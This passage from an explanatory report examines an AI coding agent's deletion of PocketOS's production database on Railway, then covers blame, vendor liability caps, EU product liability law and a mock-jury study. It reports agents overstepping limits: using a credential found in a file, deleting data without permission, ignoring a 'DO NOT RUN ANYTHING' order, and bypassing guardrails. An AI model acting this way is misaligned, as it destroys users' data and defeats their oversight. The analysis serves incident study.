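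The agent then sent Railway a single web request using curl, a standard command-line tool. The request contained the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. It didn't name an environment, so a person glancing at it couldn't have told whether the volume belonged to the rehearsal copy or the live service. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says it took nine seconds.

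Railway has confirmed the request, the token and the target. The events leading up to the request are less certain because, as Futurism points out, Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Neither Crane nor Railway has published anything that establishes whether PocketOS had connected its staging environment to the live volume, which would be a fault in its own set-up, or the agent simply picked the wrong volume.

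The backups disappeared with the database. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he concluded that Railway kept the copies inside the volume. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, doubted this, and Railway's later explanation supports the doubt. Railway said that deleting the volume set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. The difference became very important two days later, but on Friday the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

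### What a token for web domains could do

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full access, and that there is no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource.

He was partly wrong about this. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, posted on Railway's blog four days after the deletion, lists several levels of access. An account token gives access to everything the user has on Railway, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment in it. Outside apps can also ask users for specific permissions through a login screen. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab says the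 right scope existed but concedes that Railway made the broadest token the easiest to create.

A narrower token would probably not have saved the database. A writer for The Daily WTF created a Railway project token and found that its scope depended on where in the dashboard he started. Railway never let him choose which operations to permit, and even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment. A script that changes the live service's domains needs a token for the production environment, and that token can also delete production volumes. Crane was therefore right on the point that mattered most to him, which was that Railway's ordinary tokens didn't let him allow domain changes while forbidding database deletion.

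### How long the outage lasted and what came back

The AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* date the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's statement on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon.

The length of the outage is harder to establish. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, and other accounts repeat the figure. It seems to come from Crane's post, where he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the three-month-old copy, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. PocketOS was therefore completely down for less than 30 hours, but it lacked its recent data for about two days. Computing's *AI coding agent goes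 rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reports that the recovery took two days.

Crane announced on Sunday, 26 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway says he got all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Nobody has published a check of the records, but Crane had good reason to complain about a partial recovery and praised Railway instead. Reports of permanent loss come from the first two days or repeat accounts from then. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still refers to "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

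On Saturday morning, before the data was recovered, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS presumably then had to combine the recovered database with whatever the firms had entered in the meantime.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. Crane agreed that Cooper had acted quickly, saying he stepped in "the moment he found out". Yet Crane had written to Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and his post quotes a reply from Cooper and complains that Cooper hadn't responded in public. Perhaps Cooper saw the message and didn't grasp how serious it was. Railway had only 35 employees for 3 million users at the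 time, and it was a weekend. But Railway says it keeps separate disaster backups for every customer, and on Saturday nobody there could tell Crane whether they would help him.

### The complaint about Cursor

Crane accused Cursor of advertising protection it didn't provide. He quoted its documentation on guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" capable of destroying production environments. He had written safety rules into his project's configuration, and he had paid for the most expensive model, so Cursor couldn't tell him that he should have used a better one. He also listed earlier failures, including one in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything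 until the user approves.

The Daily WTF answered that Cursor's documentation is clear about the limits of these guardrails. Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools. It asks the user to approve every action by a tool connected through MCP, a standard way of linking agents to outside services, unless the user has exempted that tool. The site concluded that the PocketOS team had turned off its protections.

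But the agent didn't use Railway's MCP connection. It ran curl with a token from a file, and an agent normally runs such a command through the coding tool's own shell. The promise that applied was therefore the one Crane quotes, about shell commands. Crane doesn't say in his post whether his team had let the agent run shell commands without asking, which is a serious omission for someone accusing a vendor of false assurances. If the team had, Crane was in much the same position as Tassos, who lost his drive in Turbo mode. If it hadn't, an advertised safeguard failed completely.

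The Daily WTF also uses Crane's list of earlier failures against him, arguing that if the dangers of Cursor were so well known, it was foolish to use it without close supervision. That criticism is fair only if Crane knew of those cases beforehand, and he may well have collected them after his own loss.

Crane had a stronger argument when he wrote that rules in a prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the service receiving a command must enforce them. Lemkin had learned the same about his code freeze. But this applies to Crane's own safety rules as much as to Cursor's, and it puts most of the responsibility on Railway. Crane did call Railway's failures "arguably worse", because they affected every customer who kept live data there.

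### Should a host carry out a valid request?

According to Crane, Cooper first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". He added that Railway had "evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI behaves. Railway runs such tests on the agent built into its own dashboard, but they could not have stopped a request from Cursor.

In Railway's blog post, by contrast, Abdelwahab wrote that the request was authenticated and that the API "honored it", as it would have done with a command from a person or from a script that releases software automatically. The best argument for this position is that customers' scripts would fail if Railway stopped to question valid requests. Those scripts run at night with nobody watching, and many of them delete things on purpose.

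The Daily WTF mostly agreed with Railway on this point. Its author had seen few cloud providers ask for confirmation through an API, since anyone who sends the right credentials presumably intends the action. Crane had suggested making the user type the volume's name, which an agent could do as easily as a person. He also suggested approval by text message or email, which would be harder for an agent to get past but would also hinder every unattended script.

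However, Railway could have accepted the request without erasing the data immediately. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. Deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A script doesn't need the old data to be erased immediately, so Railway could have applied the same delay to API deletions without breaking anyone's automation. Cooper's remark that the deletion shouldn't have been possible was more accurate than the defence that followed it.

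By Wednesday Cooper was less apologetic. He told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" using a token with full permissions had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that lacked the delay. The phrase "rogue customer AI" casts the agent as both the wrongdoer and the customer's responsibility. The blog post's title, which refers to "your AI", has a similar effect, although Abdelwahab was gentler in the text and admitted that agents were stretching the assumptions behind Railway's API.

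It's hard to call the agent's behaviour rogue when the host expected something like it. On a Latent Space podcast in May, *Railway*, Cooper said that letting AI repair live systems without safe ways to copy data and test changes would "nuke your production database", and that this was "not a matter of if, but when". He was speaking generally, but he also said that Railway had made agents a high priority for the previous six months. Crane had complained about Railway's push to attract agents. Railway promoted its MCP connection to users of coding agents on 23 April, the day before he lost his database. The connection had no part in the deletion, but Railway was inviting agents onto a platform where one old command could still erase a customer's data instantly.

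### The case against Crane

Crane also posted his account on Hacker News, as jeremyccrane, under the title *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. The post drew 407 comments in six hours, many of them hostile. One reader found "zero introspection or self criticism" in the account and said he would never trust his data to a company that reacted like this. Another said the headline should be "I deleted our production database using AI". Several asked why PocketOS had never tested its backups or kept any with a second provider. Crane replied that his team had followed Cursor's rules, had thought all its keys were protected and had trusted the backups of a widely used company.

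The Daily WTF made the most careful case against Crane. It faulted PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it, not reading the documentation for something as important as backups, and relying for those backups on the company that hosted the live database. The three-month-old copy makes that reliance worse, because it suggests that PocketOS had once kept backups outside Railway's system and then stopped. The site also criticized Railway, calling it a terrible idea to delete backups along with the volume, but objected that Crane had left PocketOS off his list of failures.

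The criticism of Crane over the token is weaker. He should have kept it somewhere safer, and he could have checked what it allowed. But he had created it for a harmless job, and Railway admits it made the wrong choice the easy one. One commenter on Hacker News called it "bad hygiene but an understandable mistake", which seems about right.

Crane's backups are much harder to defend. A mistyped command or a stolen password could have exposed the same weakness, so it had nothing to do with AI. He quotes the sentence that would have warned him and describes it as "buried" in the documentation. But his customers couldn't run their businesses without these records, so he had good reason to read the page about backups. If he had stored a copy from Thursday night somewhere else, he would have lost less than a day's bookings.

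Grigorev had made a similar discovery about AWS two months earlier and published a list of what he would do differently. All five of Crane's demands were for vendors to change, but he also advised Railway's other customers to check their tokens and make sure they had another copy of their data, which was very close to what his critics were telling him.

### No answer from Cursor or Anthropic

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have responded publicly. ABC News asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither report includes a reply. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

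Neither company was under much pressure to give one, because Railway was answering questions and had the data. Some of the coverage also confused the companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", which would lead readers to hold Anthropic to Cursor's promises about guardrails. Leib called Cursor Railway's code editor, so his readers would think Railway's own product had deleted its customer's data.

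Crane put little blame on Anthropic. He attributed the incident to failures by Cursor and Railway and a failure of backup design, and said he would write separately about how far the model was responsible. But the deletion began almost exactly like the search for tokens that Anthropic had already recorded in its incident log, so the company also had something to explain.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

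On the path model, blame for this unintended loss again depends on obligation and capacity.

| Party | A cheap precaution | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep a recent copy with another company | To run its customers' bookings and keep their records |
| Railway | Give API deletions the delay its website already had | Backups that would protect data, by Crane's account |
| Cursor | Stop and ask before a command that deletes remote data | Guardrails that "can stop" destructive commands |
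| Anthropic | Train the model to ask when a credential fails | Nothing that Crane cites |

Railway's precaution probably required the least effort for the number of people it protected. The company had already built the delay for its website, and extended it to the API within four days of the deletion. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements he was discussing with Crane had all been in development beforehand. He meant this as reassurance, but it also shows that Railway knew its protections were incomplete. Railway could have foreseen the loss more easily than Crane, because its engineers knew that the API had no delay and he had no reason to suspect this.

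Railway's obligation to Crane is less clear. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's philosophy had always been to make every action reversible. He published this after the deletion, so Crane can't have relied on it, but it suggests that Railway thought the API fell short of its own standard. However, Railway stated in its documentation that deleting a volume also deleted its backups, so it could say that it had promised nothing more. Crane answered that a copy deleted along with the original shouldn't be called a backup.

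PocketOS could also have cheaply kept a recent copy of the data elsewhere, and it had the clearest obligation of any party. That obligation was to the rental firms, some of which had been customers for five years. They couldn't inspect Railway's API or Crane's backups, and they had not chosen the agent. To them, PocketOS was the vendor, and it had lost their data. Crane sympathised with them and worked through Saturday to help, but he described them as victims of his suppliers, which leaves out his own decision to depend on those suppliers for every recent copy.

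Railway therefore deserves most of the blame for letting one request instantly erase a live database. PocketOS shares the blame for what followed, because with an outside copy, recovery would have taken a few hours instead of a weekend. Cursor's share depends on the approval setting, which Crane didn't mention. Anthropic's share is the hardest to judge. Better training might have made the agent stop and ask, but no developer can yet guarantee that a model always will, which is one reason the other three companies needed their own precautions.

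### What Railway repaired and conceded

Railway's main fix was to make every deletion through the API reversible for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups, so they no longer appear lost as soon as a volume is deleted. For tokens, it promised only to review how it presents the access levels, so that users can see what each one allows. Abdelwahab wrote that tokens should have scopes that match the task, but said this was unfinished. Crane had asked for tokens that can be limited to particular operations, which clearer labels on the existing levels wouldn't provide.

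Railway admitted that its API had been an exception to its own safety rule and that it had steered users towards tokens with too much access. Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway appeared "to admit some culpability". Masad had been blunter about Replit's deletion. Railway made its admissions in the middle of a post that discussed the dangers of other companies' agents and then recommended Railway's own.

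A delay of 48 hours is also rather short; Replit allows seven days. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed immediately and would have been in time, but a company that closed for the weekend might not have found out until Monday, when only Railway's disaster backups could have helped.

Two of the other measures in Railway's response would have done little for PocketOS. On the Monday, Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails as "very topical" after the deletion. Its two restrictions at the time controlled how a team exposed its services to the internet, and neither limited deletions. Abdelwahab also recommended the MCP connection, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it has permission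 to use, and connecting through MCP doesn't remove old tokens from the user's computer. Railway already had safer routes in April, and the agent bypassed them by using a token it found in a file.

Railway's later work on recovery is more useful. Its *Changelog #0306* (2026), from September, introduced typed commands for managing backup schedules and for restoring a database to a chosen moment. A restore creates a separate copy, so a mistaken one doesn't damage the original. This covers losses that the 48-hour delay can't, such as an agent emptying the tables inside a volume without deleting the volume. The release also gives agents more control over customers' databases, because Railway designed the commands for agents as well as people and lets an agent connect through MCP with the user's existing login.

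### What became of the legal threat

On the Saturday, Crane wrote, "We've contacted legal counsel," and said he was documenting everything. He didn't say whom he might sue or for what. He then believed that three months of his customers' records were gone, and he said he was "appalled" by Railway's response.

He sounded different once the data was back, writing that he had always loved Railway's service and wanted to help improve it. On the Tuesday he told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish on AI", but added, "I thought we were protected." Cooper said Railway was working with him directly on changes to the platform. None of the coverage mentions a lawsuit, a settlement or compensation, so the contact with a lawyer is the last known legal step.

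Once the data was recovered, PocketOS lost what would have been the largest part of any claim. It could still have sought compensation for a weekend of disrupted business and the work of rebuilding bookings by hand, but its chances would have depended heavily on the terms it had accepted from Railway and Cursor.

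## What contracts and product liability law say about lost data

Masad promised Lemkin a refund, but most people who lose data to an agent get no such offer from the vendor's chief executive. Without one, a customer has to rely on the contract or the law. The vendors' contracts leave the customer with nearly all of the loss. EU product liability law can override those contracts, and from 9 December 2026 it covers some deleted data, but not the business records lost in most of the well-known cases.

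### Fourteen documents from nine providers

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared the terms of nine AI coding tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub, Cursor and Replit. Treude chose the tools by checking a published survey of 90 coding assistants against industry lists and keeping those whose terms were public. He collected 14 documents as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read them independently, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed.

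The providers consistently gave users rights in what the AI produced and made them responsible for checking it. OpenAI's users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", and GitHub's must make sure suggested code breaks no law. Treude thinks this division is coherent when a person reads each suggestion before using it. It is less coherent for agents, because the terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however many steps it took alone. Under such terms, it makes no difference whether Grigorev typed "terraform destroy" himself or Claude proposed it.

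Treude compared the documents' wording and doesn't claim that a court would enforce it. Some of the documents also have little to do with agents. For Amazon's CodeWhisperer he had only a 2023 service level agreement, and one of his two Google documents was Google's general terms from 2024. His study is therefore better evidence of a common pattern in the wording than of what any one vendor would owe after a deletion.

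Most of the clauses he quotes are about output that may be wrong, such as faulty code or false statements. Anthropic's terms also cover the actions its products take.

### Responsibility for "Actions"

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as steps the services take on a user's behalf, such as "software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". Under the terms, users are responsible for all Actions, accept them "solely at your own risk" and acknowledge that they may not work as intended. According to Anthropic, these terms apply to Claude Code on its Free, Pro and Max plans. A user on one of those plans whose agent empties a folder has therefore agreed to be responsible for the deletion.

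The terms also tell users not to rely on Actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". This is reasonable for a summary, which a person can check before sending it to anyone, but a user would have to check a deletion before it runs, because checking afterwards doesn't bring the files back. That means checking at the approval prompt, where people refused few dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study. If Claude Code's automated check misses a dangerous command, the consumer terms still make the user responsible.

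*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with the terms that govern them, using 121 archived items. It found a similar mismatch at Cursor, whose terms make users responsible for evaluating every suggestion, while its documentation describes a product that can approve low-risk code changes by itself.

They also looked for any record that would show a user had done the checking the terms require, and found none in the documentation they collected. They write that GitHub's approval step for running automated jobs on an agent's code "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement". Their study is about changes to code, but the same problem would arise with a deletion. The vendor's log would show that the user clicked "approve" but not whether she had read the command or could have understood it, so it would help the vendor more than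 her. The finding needs some caution because outside readers refuted five of the study's eight claims that something was missing from the documentation.

### What a subscriber could recover

Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for all damages, even foreseeable ones. In case a court doesn't accept that exclusion, they also cap total liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which govern Cursor, have the same cap but exclude only indirect losses such as lost profits, so a Cursor customer can claim a direct loss up to the cap.

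Suppose Tomas, a freelance web designer in Chicago, has paid $100 a month for Claude Max for over a year. The agent deletes a client's nearly finished website, and he has no other copy. He spends $1,300 on a failed attempt to recover it and 80 hours rebuilding it, worth $6,000 at his usual rate of $75 an hour. He also refunds the client $2,000 for the delay. His total loss is $9,300, and six months of his payments come to $600. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Sued for Fraud*, Anthropic also sells a Max plan at $200. The table compares the caps for customers on both Max plans, and for some other customers, with the same loss.

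| Customer | Cap | Share of the $9,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, free plan | $100 | 1% |
| Cursor, paying $20 a month | $120 | 1% |
| Claude Max, $100 a month | $600 | 6% |
| Claude Max, $200 a month | $1,200 | 13% |
| Anthropic business customer, paying $300 a month | $3,600 | 39% |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the last row, cover business plans and developers who pay for direct access to the models. They raise the liability cap to twelve months' fees but exclude damages for lost data, lost profits and lost business. To recover the cost of rebuilding a website, a business customer would have to argue that it is a direct loss rather than a loss of data. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 also capped liability at twelve months' fees, with some exceptions.

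These caps depend on what the customer paid, not on what the agent destroyed. They are defensible because a vendor charging $100 a month doesn't know whether a subscriber's folder holds a school essay or a company's accounts, and the subscriber can protect it with a backup. With unlimited liability, the vendor might charge far more or keep its agent away from anything valuable. Anthropic states in its terms that it wouldn't offer the service without these limits. But the same cap applies whether nobody could have predicted the agent's mistake or the vendor had known about the fault for months. A vendor that expects to pay at most $600 for a deletion has little financial reason to prevent one, apart from protecting its reputation.

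A customer can even owe the vendor money. Anthropic's consumer terms require customers to indemnify the company, meaning cover its losses, for anything arising from their use of Actions or from products they build with the service. If Tomas's client sued Anthropic over the website, Anthropic could ask Tomas to pay its legal costs and any damages. Treude found that Replit's terms also include a broad indemnity. Cursor's indemnity is limited to misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, and claims about the customer's input. Anthropic's business customers usually have more money than its individual subscribers but promise less. Their indemnity covers only claims about the data they supply or uses that Anthropic prohibits.

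### When the agent runs without asking

Under Cursor's terms of 1 September 2026, anyone who switches on the feature that runs code without review takes on all the risks, including "data loss", and is "solely responsible" for the results. In return, Anysphere promises to label the feature clearly.

A claim by PocketOS against Cursor could depend largely on whether PocketOS had switched this feature on, which Crane didn't say. If the feature was on, PocketOS had accepted the risk. If it was off, Crane could argue that the clause didn't apply, but he would still face the cap and a more general clause under which users bear all risks of using Cursor's suggestions. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Anysphere added the general clause in June 2025, ten months before the deletion. Some business customers have a different contract, Anysphere's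 *Master Services Agreement*, which is on a page now headed "Cursor is now Grok Build".

In August 2026 Anysphere also changed where customers can bring a claim. According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, disputes used to go to arbitration, a private hearing whose result binds both sides, and now go to courts in two Texas counties. As written, the new rule also covers losses from before the change. Court cases are usually public, and a judgment about one deletion could help other customers. But customers can't join together in a class action, and hardly anyone would hire a Texas lawyer on their own to recover $120. They have one year to bring a federal claim and two to bring a state one.

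Anthropic has gone longer without changing its consumer terms. ConductAtlas found that the October 2025 version, under which disputes go to courts in San Francisco, was still in place a year later.

Replit's chief executive, Masad, called the deletion of Lemkin's data unacceptable. But under Replit's terms of 3 August 2026, as ConductAtlas quotes them, the company "will not be liable for any direct, indirect" or other damages, as far as the law allows, and use of the service is "entirely at your own risk". Masad was accepting blame, while the terms limit legal liability, so the two don't strictly conflict. Still, a customer who lost data this way today would depend on Replit's goodwill for a refund. ConductAtlas reports that Replit removed its specific warning about AI output in July 2026, but this makes little difference if the general exclusion covers the same losses. In its guide to shared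 responsibilities, Replit asks users to treat approval of an agent's sensitive actions "as a real review, not a click-through".

OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over its models' output, but Treude notes that they lose this protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Although the protection wouldn't pay for a deleted database, this condition shows that switching off a safeguard can have contractual consequences beyond the immediate danger. Google's general terms confirm that users own their content, but that doesn't help someone like Tassos, whose files no longer exist.

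### Suing in the United States

A customer can also claim that a company was negligent. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), American courts generally require that the company had a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the damage, and that the connection between the two is close enough to count legally. An AI system can't be a defendant or pay compensation, so a claimant who blames the agent must still connect its mistake to a person or company.

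The customer's own carelessness also matters, and its effect varies widely between states. Suppose a deletion costs a small company $80,000, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the company for having no separate backup, 45% to the host and 15% to the tool vendor. In some states, a court would deduct the company's share and award it $48,000. In states that follow contributory negligence, the company would get nothing because it was partly at fault. Other states deny recovery only when the customer's share of the fault passes a threshold of about half. There the company would get $48,000, but could get nothing if the jury assigned it 51% of the fault. The complaint that PocketOS should have kept its own backups could therefore reduce or eliminate an award, depending on the state.

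States also differ on how defendants split the damages. If each pays only for its own fault, the host owes $36,000 and the vendor $12,000. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the full $48,000 from either. This protects the company if one defendant is bankrupt, but the vendor could end up paying four times its share.

All these figures assume that the contracts allow the claim. Anthropic's cap explicitly covers negligence. Cursor's doesn't name it but applies to all claims in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. American courts generally enforce such limits between businesses, although many won't for gross negligence or deliberate harm. Many also apply the economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims for purely financial losses. PocketOS's customers, the rental firms, had no contract with Cursor or Railway, so they hadn't agreed to any cap, but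 the rule could defeat their claims too because they mainly lost business and working time.

Crane's complaint that Cursor had promised guardrails might fit better as a claim about misleading advertising. IBTimes UK reports that subscribers have brought such a claim against Anthropic in federal court over the usage limits on its Max plans, and are seeking class-action status. The case isn't about deletions, but the subscribers also argue that the product fell short of what the company advertised. Anysphere could reply that its terms are the "entire and exclusive understanding" with the customer, so a sentence in its documentation isn't part of the contract. A group claim is also easier to bring over usage limits, where many subscribers have nearly the same loss, than over deletions, which differ from one customer to the next. Suing individually over a $9,300 loss may cost more than the customer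 could win.

### Deleted data under the EU's new directive

European consumers have more protection. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* has a similar cap on liability, at six months' payments or €100, but the cap doesn't apply to rights that a company can't legally remove, such as the right to a service that is of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. Consumers can also sue in their local courts. However, these terms forbid business use and exclude lost profits, so a freelancer like Tomas would have had less protection in Europe than he might expect.

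The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) allows claims that don't depend on a contract. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exception may cover OpenClaw, but a company that built OpenClaw into a paid product could still be liable for that product.

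A claimant has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how the company presents it and how people can be expected to use it. A court can presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the company withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The second presumption helps a claimant whose vendor holds the logs.

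When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Saw_Moe lost a week's work to Anthropic's Claude running in Google's Antigravity. In a similar case that the directive covered, the user could claim full compensation from Google, leaving it to divide the cost with Anthropic. Terms of service can't cap or exclude this liability. But a court can reduce or refuse the award if the user was also at fault, so the arguments about Turbo mode and missing backups would continue.

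The directive counts destroyed or corrupted data as damage only if the data was not used for professional purposes at all. Physical property, by contrast, is excluded only when it was used exclusively for work. If a defective product ruined a laptop that its owner used for both work and leisure, she could claim for the laptop but not for any files she used for both. The EU's legislators said the stricter rule for data was meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

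Suppose a retired teacher in Lisbon buys an agent released in 2027 and asks it to clear a program's temporary files, but it erases the drive that holds her family photographs. This looks like an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and the photographs had no professional purpose, so she should have a good claim. If she pays a specialist €1,400 to recover them, she can claim that amount. If she has a free backup, she has probably suffered no financial loss. If the photographs are gone for good, her claim may be worth little, possibly less than the recovery fee, because family photographs have no market price and national law decides whether she can claim for distress.

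Tassos couldn't have used these rules, because he lost his files in 2025. If the same thing happened with a newer product, the rules would still exclude any pictures he used for his work as a photographer and graphic designer.

A company can't claim under the directive for a lost database, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. PocketOS and SaaStr couldn't claim for their records, nor could a production company claim for a lost television season. The directive would help most with losses like the family photographs described on Google's developer forum. The businesses in the most widely reported cases have to negotiate better contracts, buy insurance or keep backups.

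The rules apply through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. They cover products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. This test is harder to apply to agents than to cars because vendors update agents every few weeks, and under the directive an update that substantially modifies a product can count as a new release. Replacing an old coding tool's underlying model and letting it delete files without asking probably counts, while correcting a typing error clearly does not. Companies and claimants are likely to disagree about many updates in between.

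Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vendors may find this defence hard to use after a deletion. Anthropic has published examples of overeager agents from its own incident log, so it could hardly argue that nobody could have known of the danger.

### Insurance for broken promises

Hua and colleagues proposed another remedy in October 2026, which would pay without a lawsuit. They object that compensation now depends on slow human decisions, bears little relation to the loss and may require logs the vendor controls. Under their plan, a vendor writes a promise as a rule a computer can check, such as "no destructive action without permission". The vendor then deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions.

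As the agent works, the surrounding program records each tool use and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record. If anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the fingerprint. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a deposit, which discourages invented claims. The vendor then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which checks whether the agent broke the rule. If it did, the user receives a fixed payment. The user also wins if the record is missing or has changed, so a vendor gains nothing by hiding it.

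The researchers tested the rules on recorded agent runs from three sets of standard tasks. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, which would rise to 79.8% if the agents also recorded structured data such as the user's consent. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean runs. Detection was above 90% in tests where an attacker was manipulating the agent, but only 16% to 19% in simulated customer service without the extra data. With OpenClaw, the system caught three of eight violations, too small a sample to establish a rate.

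The paper also considers nine real incidents. Insurance could have covered Lemkin's loss if Replit had listed its database tool as destructive and recorded that nobody had authorised the command. Covering the loss of Yue's emails would have required OpenClaw to store her consent as data, outside the conversation it later summarised, and to delete the emails through a dedicated tool. If OpenClaw had used a shell command instead, the system could have flagged an unapproved command but not the emails it deleted. The same limit applies to an incident in July 2026, when an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder path wrong and ran a delete command on a user's entire home directory. A promise could have required approval for that exact command, but the system couldn't have worked out which files it would erase. The paper finds no way to cover an agent that published an article attacking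 a software maintainer, because no simple rule can decide whether an article is defamatory.

Several other losses would be hard to insure for the same reasons. Tassos's agent, PocketOS's agent and the one that erased 48,218 files all deleted data through commands or scripts. Grigorev agreed to the command that removed his database, so a promise to ask permission would have been kept. Tassos had arguably given permission in advance by choosing Turbo mode. This kind of insurance pays when an agent acts without permission, but users often lose data because they permitted something they didn't understand.

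The payment also doesn't depend on the value of the lost data. The vendor chooses the amount in advance, and the paper leaves open how to set it. In the paper's example, the vendor deposits 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and promises 0.1 ether for each violation, enough for ten claims. If a faulty update deleted data for hundreds of customers at once, the first ten would be paid and the others would have to wait for the vendor to deposit more.

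## How people assign fault in experiments

An American jury may have to divide the fault for a loss into percentages before the court can work out who owes what. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to do this. In one of the four scenarios, an AI deletes a company's records.

### A slow website and a full server

In the scenario, Mr V owns an online electronics shop and his neighbour, Mr U, owns a restaurant. They share a server to save money, much as Grigorev put two websites into one Terraform project. Mr V set up and manages the server, and he stored both businesses' data there without labelling whose files were whose. The server's provider emailed him twice to recommend labels and its free backups, but he used neither. Mr U then gave the password to an AI called GenAIZ and asked it to fix his restaurant's slow website. He didn't mention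 that the server also held Mr V's data.

GenAIZ found that the server was full. Restaurants have to resolve complaints about food deliveries within two days, so GenAIZ assumed that order and delivery records more than a week old were irrelevant. It deleted them without asking Mr U. Most of them belonged to the electronics shop. For months Mr V couldn't process pre-orders, returns or repairs, which cost him $100,000. He sued Mr U and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed GenAIZ.

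Participants first learned a simplified version of the negligence test, in which a careless act counts as fault only if it caused the harm and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of the four scenarios. Three of the four involved a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, and an unpublished novel that leaked through an AI's training data.

Participants also answered yes-or-no questions taken from the path model of blame, using facts the researchers supplied. In the data-loss scenario, all three parties had contributed to the loss and none had intended it, but their obligations differed.

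| Party | Obligation to prevent the loss | Capacity to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mr V, the victim | Yes, because he had promised to manage the server properly | He could have made backups and labelled the files |
| Z Inc., the AI company | No, because nobody required it to check who owned the data | It could easily have made GenAIZ ask before deleting files |
| Mr U, the user | No, because he had no role in managing the server | He could have mentioned the other data in his request |

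Parties in real disputes argue about these points. Crane's main complaint about Cursor was that it had promised to stop destructive commands, which would oblige it to do so. In the experiment, the researchers had already settled the question of obligation in the company's favour. They wrote the facts so that Mr V would deserve about half of the fault and Z Inc. about a quarter. The jurors' percentages therefore partly reflect those choices.

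Participants divided the fault three times. In the first round, they could give some of it to the AI. In the second, they learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, so they had to divide all of it among Mr V, Z Inc. and Mr U. In the third, they learned how a court turns percentages of fault into money.

### How many people blamed the AI

In the first round, 36.3% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two scenarios. The AI was given some of the fault in 37.1% of answers about the data loss and 39.6% of those about the leaked novel, but only 15.6% for the fake kidnapping and 9.5% for the weight-loss plan, where the AI company had done nothing to cause the harm.

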